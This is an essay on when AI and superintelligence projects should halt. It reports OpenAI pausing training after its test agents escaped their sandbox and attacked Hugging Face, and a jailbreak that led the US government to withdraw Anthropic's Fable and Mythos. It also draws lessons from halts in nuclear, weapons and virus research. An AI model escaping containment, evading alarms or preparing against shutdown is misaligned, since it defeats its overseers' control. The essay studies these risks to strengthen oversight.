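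The release came six days after the large run restarted, but it didn't depend on that run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI could therefore pause its most ambitious training for weeks and still release a new product. The same halt would be harder for a project with nothing else to deliver.

### What the framework required

OpenAI's published framework did not require the stops in July. OpenAI had not given a Critical rating to the research model behind most of the attack, so the framework's rules for development did not apply to it. The rules for release did not apply either, because the company never meant to release the model.

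The framework gave the August decision a much better basis, since a Critical rating would trigger the rules for development. OpenAI acted a little earlier than the wording required, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

OpenAI improvised most of the rest. It defined the new security requirements over several weeks while work was paused, and decided run by run what could resume. This may have produced better rules than staff could have written in advance, because by then they knew how the agents had escaped. But OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting while every day of delay was costing it money.

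Even the trigger for the two-week pause is unclear. In September, OpenAI said it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. In August, it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave a broader reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026): the company had always said it would act if "we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety. Axios took this as a hint that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but OpenAI later called Astra its most aligned model to date.

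The reason for a halt determines what would count as a fix. Better sandboxes address a containment failure, but they don't show that a model has become less inclined to escape. OpenAI asked for evidence of alignment before it restarted the largest run, which suggests it saw both problems.

Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. On 26 August, after more than a month of stopping and restarting work, the company was still writing clearer rules on who could stop a run or approve a restart.

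The outside checks mostly concerned the attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did only up to 13 July, a week before the halt began, so it could not assess whether OpenAI stopped enough or restarted too soon. OpenAI's announcements name no outside body that approved the restart. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the investigation objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

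### How people read the pause

Supporters of the pause saw OpenAI acting on its own warnings. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), Matt Sayar of the security firm ArmorCode said it was good to see a large developer consider the risk of releasing such models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. No law required OpenAI to do so, and the delay was expensive. The same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

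John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that these companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not put them in place themselves. He wanted outside oversight. Nick Mo of Ridge Security objected that criminals already use openly available models with similar abilities, so restricting access mainly hampers legitimate customers. Mo's objection is a stronger argument against limiting release than against stopping a training run whose agents might escape.

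Strand is right about the weeks before 19 July, when OpenAI had repeated warnings and stopped very little. The company did much better once it knew about the attack. But it chose the threshold, the length of the pause and the evidence for restarting, and judged that evidence itself. Outsiders can see that OpenAI made sacrifices to be cautious, but they can't tell whether it was cautious enough.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

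Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon warned administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. According to a source at Anthropic, officials called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not explain.

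At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everybody. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Dario Amodei called Lutnick to point out that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

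The order stopped access but not development. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, which must have disrupted some research, but American staff could still work with them and train a successor. If the government had been worried about what the model might do inside the company, the order would have done very little about it.

### Was the evidence good enough?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The company added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

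Anthropic later published tests to support this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, including one of its small, cheap ones, could also reproduce the one working attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its products back. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

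The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's attitude. Officials had spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that a telephone call had prompted the order. He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was necessary.

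Nobody had written this trigger in advance. An executive order on AI, signed ten days earlier, had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release. As Perez points out, the order expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval.

The government did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis doubtful. One rule cited in the letter covers military intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners. Export law also covers the release of a technology, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers. The government could reply that a rival might train its own model on millions of those answers. The law would fit much better if a foreign employee had direct access to the weights, which are the technology itself.

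Four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the restriction, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other models still on sale had the same abilities. A project's leaders should be able to answer all of these questions before they order a halt of any length.

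### How Anthropic got its models back

At first, the only condition for resuming was that Anthropic satisfy the government. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a story carried by Fortune. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes it considered sufficient. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, and the National Security Agency disagreed and asked for more.

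Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming work more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

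Government experts at CAISI tested the fix, which was better than in OpenAI's case, where the developer judged its own repairs. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the order, so it was not a neutral judge of whether the order had been necessary. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had withdrawn a well-protected model because of one gap in its safeguards.

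The commentary *The Once and Future Fable 2* harshly criticizes the government's conduct but warns against assuming that the company will be right next time. A developer that is wrong about the danger will probably object just as confidently as one that is right. The case therefore supports agreeing on evidence and procedure beforehand more than it supports taking away the government's power to stop a model.

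### What carries over to a national project

The responses did not match the strength of the evidence. In June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents under test were using a shared program to get further into the network, and let them continue. That same month, the government took a public Anthropic model offline within a day of hearing about a jailbreak that seems to have been minor. OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by stopping its test, while Anthropic's customers lost a product they relied on. A rule that agents found outside their assigned environment must be stopped at once would have ended OpenAI's run on 27 June, regardless of what the staff on call thought.

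Both cases also show why a project's conditions for resuming work should match the cause of the halt. Blocking one technique was a reasonable condition for Fable because the complaint was about that technique, but closing one hole in Artifactory was not enough because the agents were actively looking for others. When a model has found its own way past a barrier, the project should repair the barrier and also require evidence about the model's behaviour before resuming.

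The cases are less informative about long halts. Neither company halted its whole programme. OpenAI paused only some of its frontier training and went back to smaller-scale work after two weeks, and Anthropic's development could continue. Nobody knows whether a government would keep a project stopped for a year while the control problem remained unsolved. The systems were also far weaker than a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents set off ordinary security alarms and stopped when staff shut down their runs. A much more capable system might avoid the alarms or prepare for the shutdown.

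A state project would also lack some of the outsiders who helped in 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its servers and announced it publicly, which helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic could publish its objections to the government's evidence, members of Congress could question the order, and at least one company sued. If a secret project's agents attacked another organisation, the victim wouldn't know whom to contact. If the project's leaders halted or restarted work on poor evidence, the people who disagreed couldn't say so in public.

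The project would have to replace these checks. A security team could compare every break-in reported elsewhere with the project's network records. Before any long halt or any restart, the board could assign a few cleared experts to argue against it, with access to the same evidence as the people recommending it.

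## What do halts in other high-risk programmes show?

The AI halts of 2026 lasted weeks, and the people in charge improvised many of the rules. Other programmes have stopped for months or years, sometimes under rules written long before. Their records show how often leaders bypass a halt and what is lost when a halt is mistaken.

### A false alarm at Los Alamos

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which researches US nuclear weapons, reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser accident partially blinded a student working there. On 16 July the director suspended all work except activities designated as critical. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) that laboratory officials believed employees had tried to cover up both incidents.

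The two disks had never existed. The laboratory's inventory listed numbers for them, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the error.

Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. All 341 low-risk ones, such as administration and unclassified computer work, had permission to restart by 18 August. Most of the 18 riskiest, which involved things like nuclear materials and classified disks, waited until some time between October and February. The halt officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began.

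The exact cost of the halt is unknown because the laboratory did not record how many hours its staff spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that oversees it, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. That is a range of 6% to 19% of the laboratory's annual operating costs. The two also counted partly suspended work differently. If a unit's wages came to $10,000 a day and only the riskiest tenth of its work was still suspended, the laboratory would have counted $1,000 a day and the NNSA $10,000. A superintelligence project should record the costs of a halt separately from the first day, or its leaders will have no way to settle arguments about them.

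Almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the nuclear weapons programme changed only one major delivery date. But it kept the other dates partly by dropping some less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse results. Laboratory officials told GAO that test results so far had matched their models' predictions, but tests of the B61 bomb led to design changes, which the halt had made harder to fit into the schedule. If a superintelligence project halted and then rushed to meet its old deadlines, its next model could be less thoroughly tested than it would have been without the halt. To avoid this, the project should postpone its deadlines by at least the length of the halt.

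Managers made an exception to let the laboratory ship a test assembly of nuclear fuel to France, which officials said avoided a delay of several years and $1 billion in extra costs. But the halt kept the Air Force from talking to the laboratory about a recalled part in its satellite sensors, which is why a halt should never cut off warnings about faults.

At the same time, the Department of Energy ordered a narrower halt, telling all its sites to stop work with the most sensitive disks and drives until they had accounted for every one. Almost all the sites had resumed this work within six weeks, and the reported cost outside Los Alamos was $13.2 million. This response fitted the alarm much better, but the Los Alamos director had wider worries, including a rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year before the halt.

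The search also turned up more than 3,400 real safety and security problems, of which 430 needed fixing before work could restart. A false alarm can therefore be useful, but the benefits at Los Alamos were limited. The laboratory had at least three further serious accidents after the halt began, and one employee who had inhaled fumes took seven weeks to report it. In 2006 a contract worker unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

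The University of California, which ran the laboratory under contract, nearly had to pay for part of the halt. The NNSA first questioned whether the laboratory had the authority to stop work. It later agreed that the laboratory did, but announced that it intended not to pay $14.3 million of the costs, including $8 million in wages for the first two days. If a national project relies on private companies, their contracts should say plainly that the government pays for halts made in good faith, because a manager who expects the company to be billed will wait for better evidence before halting.

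### Three years without an answer

In 2014, federal laboratories in the United States had a series of safety lapses with anthrax and avian flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). That October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between them through the air.

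*Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), from a working group of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB), points out that the lapses had not involved gain-of-function experiments. The pause still made sense, because a laboratory that mishandles anthrax may also mishandle something worse. A superintelligence project could use the same reasoning. If its staff keep losing track of what today's agents are doing, it shouldn't wait for an accident with a stronger model before it stops building one.

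The pause was narrow. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that might be affected (U.S. Government, 2014). Work under contract stopped, but researchers with existing grants were only asked to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. A similar exemption would make a halt to a superintelligence project ineffective, because the project's leaders could claim that all its work was urgently necessary for national security.

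The government planned to end the pause within a year but took more than three. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, whether or not anyone had shown that the research was safe. An independent risk assessment couldn't have shown this anyway. According to the minutes of an NSABB meeting (2016), the assessors had too little data on laboratory accidents to predict how likely a disaster was. They therefore compared altered viruses with natural ones. For pandemic flu, they often chose the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that it sets a very high baseline.

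Experts at the meeting criticised the assessment from both sides. Tom Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security said the 1918 virus should not be the threshold for acceptable risk, and that the claimed benefits mostly reflected the opinions of the research's supporters. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, objected that the assessors had ignored laboratories' extra safety measures. A panel deciding whether a superintelligence could be controlled would probably have the same arguments with even less data.

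NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a requirement that the health department review the riskiest work before funding it. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, lists only four projects that reached this review. Reviewers approved two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. The two approved projects had been subject to the 2014 pause, and their funding for this work did not resume until 2019.

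Four reviews could mean that such research is rare, or that most of it never reached the reviewers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, the rule applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and in 2023 government auditors urged the department to define that phrase. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department still did not consistently disclose how it weighs risks and benefits, or how many projects involve these pathogens.

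The government then repeated much of this. In May 2025, one day before an earlier replacement policy was due to take effect, a presidential order called for a new one within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH suspended funding in the meantime and accepted no requests for exceptions. The new policy was almost eleven months late. It came out on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

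*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a better halt condition than the one from 2014. A federally funded scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal research money for up to five years. AI researchers should likewise be penalised for failing to report an accident rather than for the accident itself.

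A single review body will examine borderline projects before they are funded, and it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that the rules don't apply to their work. The policy calls this body independent, but the funding agencies set it up and it can only make recommendations.

### A law that seldom ends anything

The Nunn-McCurdy law, passed in 1982, comes closest to a numerical trigger for a large government programme. It covers major US weapons programmes and is based on the cost per unit, such as the price of one aircraft. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) gives the thresholds.

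| Type of breach | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon tells Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it |

To save a programme after a critical breach, the secretary must certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control its costs.

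Between 1997 and 2009 the Pentagon recorded 74 breaches of cost-growth limits in 47 programmes, and 39 of them were critical. Only two programmes, an Army helicopter and a Navy missile defence system, failed to get recertified. The Pentagon ended at least five other programmes that had breached the limits, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Eighteen programmes breached the limits more than once, and one satellite system did so four times.

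These figures are a slightly unfair test of the current law, because most of the critical breaches came before Congress made termination the default in 2009. But the outcome was the same in 2024, when the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile after its estimated cost had risen by 81%, to about $141 billion. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a policy fact sheet, argues that the secretary can reinstate programmes however large their overruns, and that the law takes effect too late. Nearly 40% of the breaches up to 2009 came after the decision to start production, when a programme has fewer ways to change course.

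The official who grants the waiver has a conflict of interest, because that official also wants the weapon. A secretary who has spent years telling Congress that a missile is essential will find it easy to certify that it is. The record suggests that the director of a superintelligence project would nearly always waive a halt if doing so only required certifying that the work was vital.

The Pentagon also used to move the baseline. Before Congress added a comparison with the original estimate in 2006, a programme could avoid a breach by revising its estimate upwards. If costs rose 14% before each of three revisions, they would end up 48% above the original figure without crossing the 15% threshold. When the Pentagon first had to report against original estimates, it recorded 17 breaches, 13 of them against those estimates. An AI project could drift in the same way if it only required each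 model to be nearly as easy to monitor as the last, so it should compare every model with a fixed standard.

A precise measure such as unit cost can also rise without any mismanagement. If a programme spends $10 billion on development and buys 100 aircraft, development adds $100 million to the cost of each one. If Congress then halves the order, development adds $200 million to each. GAO suggested tracking development costs separately to distinguish such increases from those caused by mismanagement.

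The law rightly revokes the most recent milestone approval of a programme that survives a critical breach, and requires the programme to be restructured and approved again. An AI project that gets an exception to a halt should likewise have to go back to its last checkpoint.

### The clock at a nuclear plant

The rules at American nuclear power plants are the most developed example of halt conditions written in advance. A plant's licence includes limiting conditions for operation, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running and set deadlines for repairing it.

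Emergency diesel generators, for example, power a nuclear plant's safety systems if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard rules for one common reactor design require two working generators, though individual plants may vary the rules.

1. One generator fails, or fails a scheduled test, and the clock starts.
2. The staff have 72 hours to get it working again. If both generators are out, they have two hours to restore one.
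3. If they miss the deadline, they must stop the nuclear chain reaction within six hours.
4. They must bring the reactor down to a cold shutdown within 36 hours.

When a power plant breaks a limit, the operators on duty look up the condition and follow the listed response. They don't have to prove that an accident is likely or persuade a board. If no listed response applies, the staff have one hour to prepare and must then begin shutting down, so the rules cover even situations that their writers didn't foresee. An AI project needs a default like this more than a power plant does, because its failures will be less familiar.

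The rules allow limited exceptions. The regulator can let a plant run past a deadline if a sudden shutdown would be pointless or risky. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator can approve a departure from the rules if it is needed immediately for safety. Some plants are also allowed to calculate longer repair times from the measured risk, up to a fixed maximum.

This system failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its licence clearly prohibited any leak through the wall of the reactor's pressure system. In 2001, after cracks appeared at similar plants, the regulator's staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for its planned refuelling in the spring, and the two sides agreed to a shutdown on 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the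 reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure.

The regulator's inspector general later concluded that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The limit on leaks was strict, but it applied only once somebody had found a leak, and finding one required the shutdown that the owner wanted to postpone. A superintelligence project would have the same problem if it had to take the model out of use to detect a hidden backdoor. It should therefore schedule those inspections in advance and count any missed inspection as a failure.

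### The Manhattan Project's two questions

The Manhattan Project had no halt conditions, but its scientists twice had reason to consider stopping.

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. Edward Teller suggested that its heat might cause nitrogen in the air to undergo nuclear fusion. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel across the country to tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe soon found flaws in Teller's assumptions. Later calculations indicated that the air would always lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread.

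Compton reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of a runaway reaction had been higher than about three in a million. Bethe disputed that account, and no one seems to have written down such a limit at the time. The formal report on that risk is dated August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan. It found a runaway reaction unlikely, but by its own account the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and deserved more work.

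The physicists were right, and they checked before the first test. But they were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project could examine their work. Weapons scientists later made a serious error in a different calculation. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A superintelligence project should have any calculation this important checked by a second team that gains nothing if the work continues.

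The other question was whether the project still had a purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience before the bombs were used.

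Rotblat later recalled that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether their predictions were correct, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt anyone else to reconsider.

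Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the work carried on at full speed towards the first test in July. The leaders may have considered stopping, but they were still at war with Japan, which gave them a different reason to continue. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. No rule required anyone to decide openly whether the new reasons were good enough. About 70 scientists signed a petition to President Truman that July about the use of the bomb, but it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

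Harris and Harris want a national project to keep open the option of not building superintelligence at all. The Manhattan Project suggests that this option is lost unless someone is required to decide whether to use it. The founding rules could state the project's purpose and require a new vote, by people outside the project, whenever the facts behind that purpose change.

### How far the comparisons go

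| Case | How clear was the trigger? | Who decided? | How easy was it to get a waiver? | What could a mistake cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Left to the director's judgement | The director, with federal approval for riskier restarts | Fairly easy for critical work | Up to $370 million for the false alarm |
| Virus research pause | Clear about the viruses, vague about the experiments | The government that funded the work | An agency head could grant one | Lost research, or a pandemic |
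| Nunn-McCurdy | Exact percentages | The secretary responsible for the weapons | Easy, judging by the record | Wasted money, or a missing weapon |
| Nuclear plant limits | Named equipment and deadlines | Plant staff, under a regulator's rules | The plant can grant itself one only within set limits | Lost electricity, or a serious accident |
| Manhattan Project | None set in advance | The project's own leaders | Nothing to waive | For the atmosphere, everything |

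Nunn-McCurdy has the most exact trigger in the table but one of the weakest halts. The nuclear limits are almost as exact, and the people who want to keep running can waive them only within narrow bounds. A project with limited political capital should probably focus more on who grants waivers than on the precise threshold.

The cases are better evidence of how leaders behave than of how AI systems will. Unlike a diesel generator, an AI model might work better because it is being tested. Engineers can base a 72-hour limit on decades of records of how often generators break down, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. The physicists of 1942 had one well-defined question and knew most of the physics needed to answer it, but there are no equations yet for predicting whether a given AI system will accept correction.

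Shutting down also reduces risk less for an AI project than for a nuclear reactor. A reactor in cold shutdown still needs cooling, but its operators know where the fuel is. When an AI project halts, copies of its weights may already be outside its control, or its agents may have left programs running on other people's computers.

The other programmes also had many chances to learn. The Pentagon had 74 breaches in 13 years, and Congress changed the law as it saw how officials got round it. A superintelligence project might not get a second attempt if it lost control. It could practise beforehand on weaker models by running full halts at unannounced times and recording who asked for exemptions, who granted them and how long each copy of the model took to stop.

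## Can a project halt while its rivals continue?

If a country halts its superintelligence project while its rivals continue, one of them may finish first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The halt would then have changed who builds superintelligence without making it safer. A government needs an answer to this objection before it writes its halt conditions, because someone will raise it when a trigger is met.

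### The case for staying ahead

Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said that "the risk of not being first is high" in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to deal with. A month earlier, he had rejected calls for a pause because other countries were still developing AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

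Clayton has a point. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They think the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. A country that halted by mistake might never get a chance to catch up.

Theft makes it harder to halt while rivals continue. If Harris and Harris are right that a thief who copies the weights immediately erases the victim's lead in basic training, a security trigger would require the project to stop just when stopping is most likely to put it behind.

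AI companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, has told companies that they don't need permission to slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that his company had slowed down several times, but that one company acting alone doesn't relieve the pressure on the others. KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) notes that Clark did not say what Anthropic had slowed, or for how long. A government could force every company in its own country to stop, but nobody can force rival countries to do the same.

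Some people also want a careful developer to lead because it can set an example. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which responsible practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that a company can set an example from second place.

### If nobody can control the prize

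Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, argue that the reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces, it would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The winner would have to avoid a pre-emptive attack by nuclear-armed rivals, solve the control problem in a hurry, and then stop whoever commanded the system from overthrowing the winner's government.

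The risk of losing control of a superintelligence removes much of the gain from winning the race, but it doesn't stop a rival from continuing. A superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from an American laboratory. A halt therefore has to achieve more than stopping one project, such as buying time for research or persuading the rival to stop too.

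Suppose a government gives a score of 100 to a superintelligence that its own project controls, 40 to one that a rival controls, and 0 to one that nobody controls. If it races, it finishes first but has a 30% chance of losing control, so racing scores 70 on average. If it gives up, the rival finishes first with a 50% chance of losing control, so giving up scores 20 on average. With these numbers, racing is better than giving up unless the project's own chance of losing control is above 80%.

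A temporary halt looks much better. Suppose it halves the project's risk to 15% but creates a 10% chance that the rival finishes first. The average score is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 20, or 78.5, which is better than racing. The halt remains better than racing as long as the rival's chance of finishing first is below about 23%.

The numbers are invented, and a government that feared a rival's victory more would get a different answer. Still, Clayton's argument is much stronger against abandoning the project than against a halt no longer than the project's lead over its rivals.

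### How much time a lead can buy

A project can halt without falling behind its rival for at most the length of its lead divided by the rival's speed during the halt, measured as a fraction of the rival's normal speed. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that America led China by about four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American algorithms and on distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American ones. With a six-month lead, that implies China would advance at about half its normal speed.

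| Situation | Lead the project can spend | Rival's speed during the halt | Longest halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival doesn't need American work | 6 months | 100% | 6 months |
| The rival loses American work to copy | 6 months | 50% | 12 months |
| The same, but the project keeps 2 months in reserve | 4 months | 50% | 8 months |
| The rival has stolen the latest weights | 1 month | 100% | 1 month |

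The last row assumes that the project keeps a small lead because of its better chips and unpublished methods, and that the stolen model lets the rival work at full speed. A month might be long enough to fix the security flaw the thief used, but it is probably too short to solve a control problem.

The risk of theft is a reason to halt even if rivals continue. The AI Futures Project points out that, with American companies' present security, China might steal a superhuman model right after they build one. If the companies slowed down to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

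If a project with a six-month lead halts for four months over a false alarm, it has two months left for a real one. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are higher and safety researchers can get help from more capable AI systems. But it warns against saving the whole lead for later, since the government might change its mind or recognise the critical moment only after it has passed.

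In September 2026 Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety work. He also wrote that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about one year by itself, but not two. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the US lead by restricting chip exports and preventing theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures could make a later halt safer, but China may take them as proof that the United States intends to win.

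### Halting if the rivals do

A longer halt needs the rivals to stop as well. Whether they would stop depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one of two rivals.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 2 |
| This country races | 8 | 4 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, so each would race only if it expected the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the United States and China. If *x* is the chance that the other country holds back, a country that holds back scores 2 + 8*x* on average and one that races scores 4 + 4*x*. Holding back is therefore better when *x* is above 50%.

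Suppose racing is more dangerous for everyone, and the 8, 4 and 2 fall to 5, 3 and 1. Holding back is then better whenever *x* is above about 29%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough, since countries that fear the race itself can tolerate more doubt about each other.

A government that shared Clayton's confidence in being first might give racing alone a score of 12. Racing would then score 4 + 8*x*, which is always two points better than holding back, so verification would not change its choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is about whether a country could win alone and stay in control, so evidence that control is too difficult might do more to secure an agreement than better inspections would.

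Any agreement would still need inspections. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated 35 measures that could support a coordinated halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They found no technical obstacle to 15 of the measures, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Eight others lacked even working prototypes, including chips that report their own location and software that monitors what chips are doing.

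Rivals could agree to shut down whole data centres sooner than they could agree to halt only the training of new models, because a full shutdown is easier to verify. Inspectors can check that a data centre has no power, but it is much harder to show that its chips are only answering customers' questions and not training a new model. But a full shutdown would stop useful AI services, which would make it expensive and unpopular.

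One of MIRI's plans avoids some of this by stopping only the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are few and huge, so countries could check on one another without inspecting what any computer is running. Existing chips would keep running, so the plan works best if governments adopt it before anyone has enough chips to build dangerous AI.

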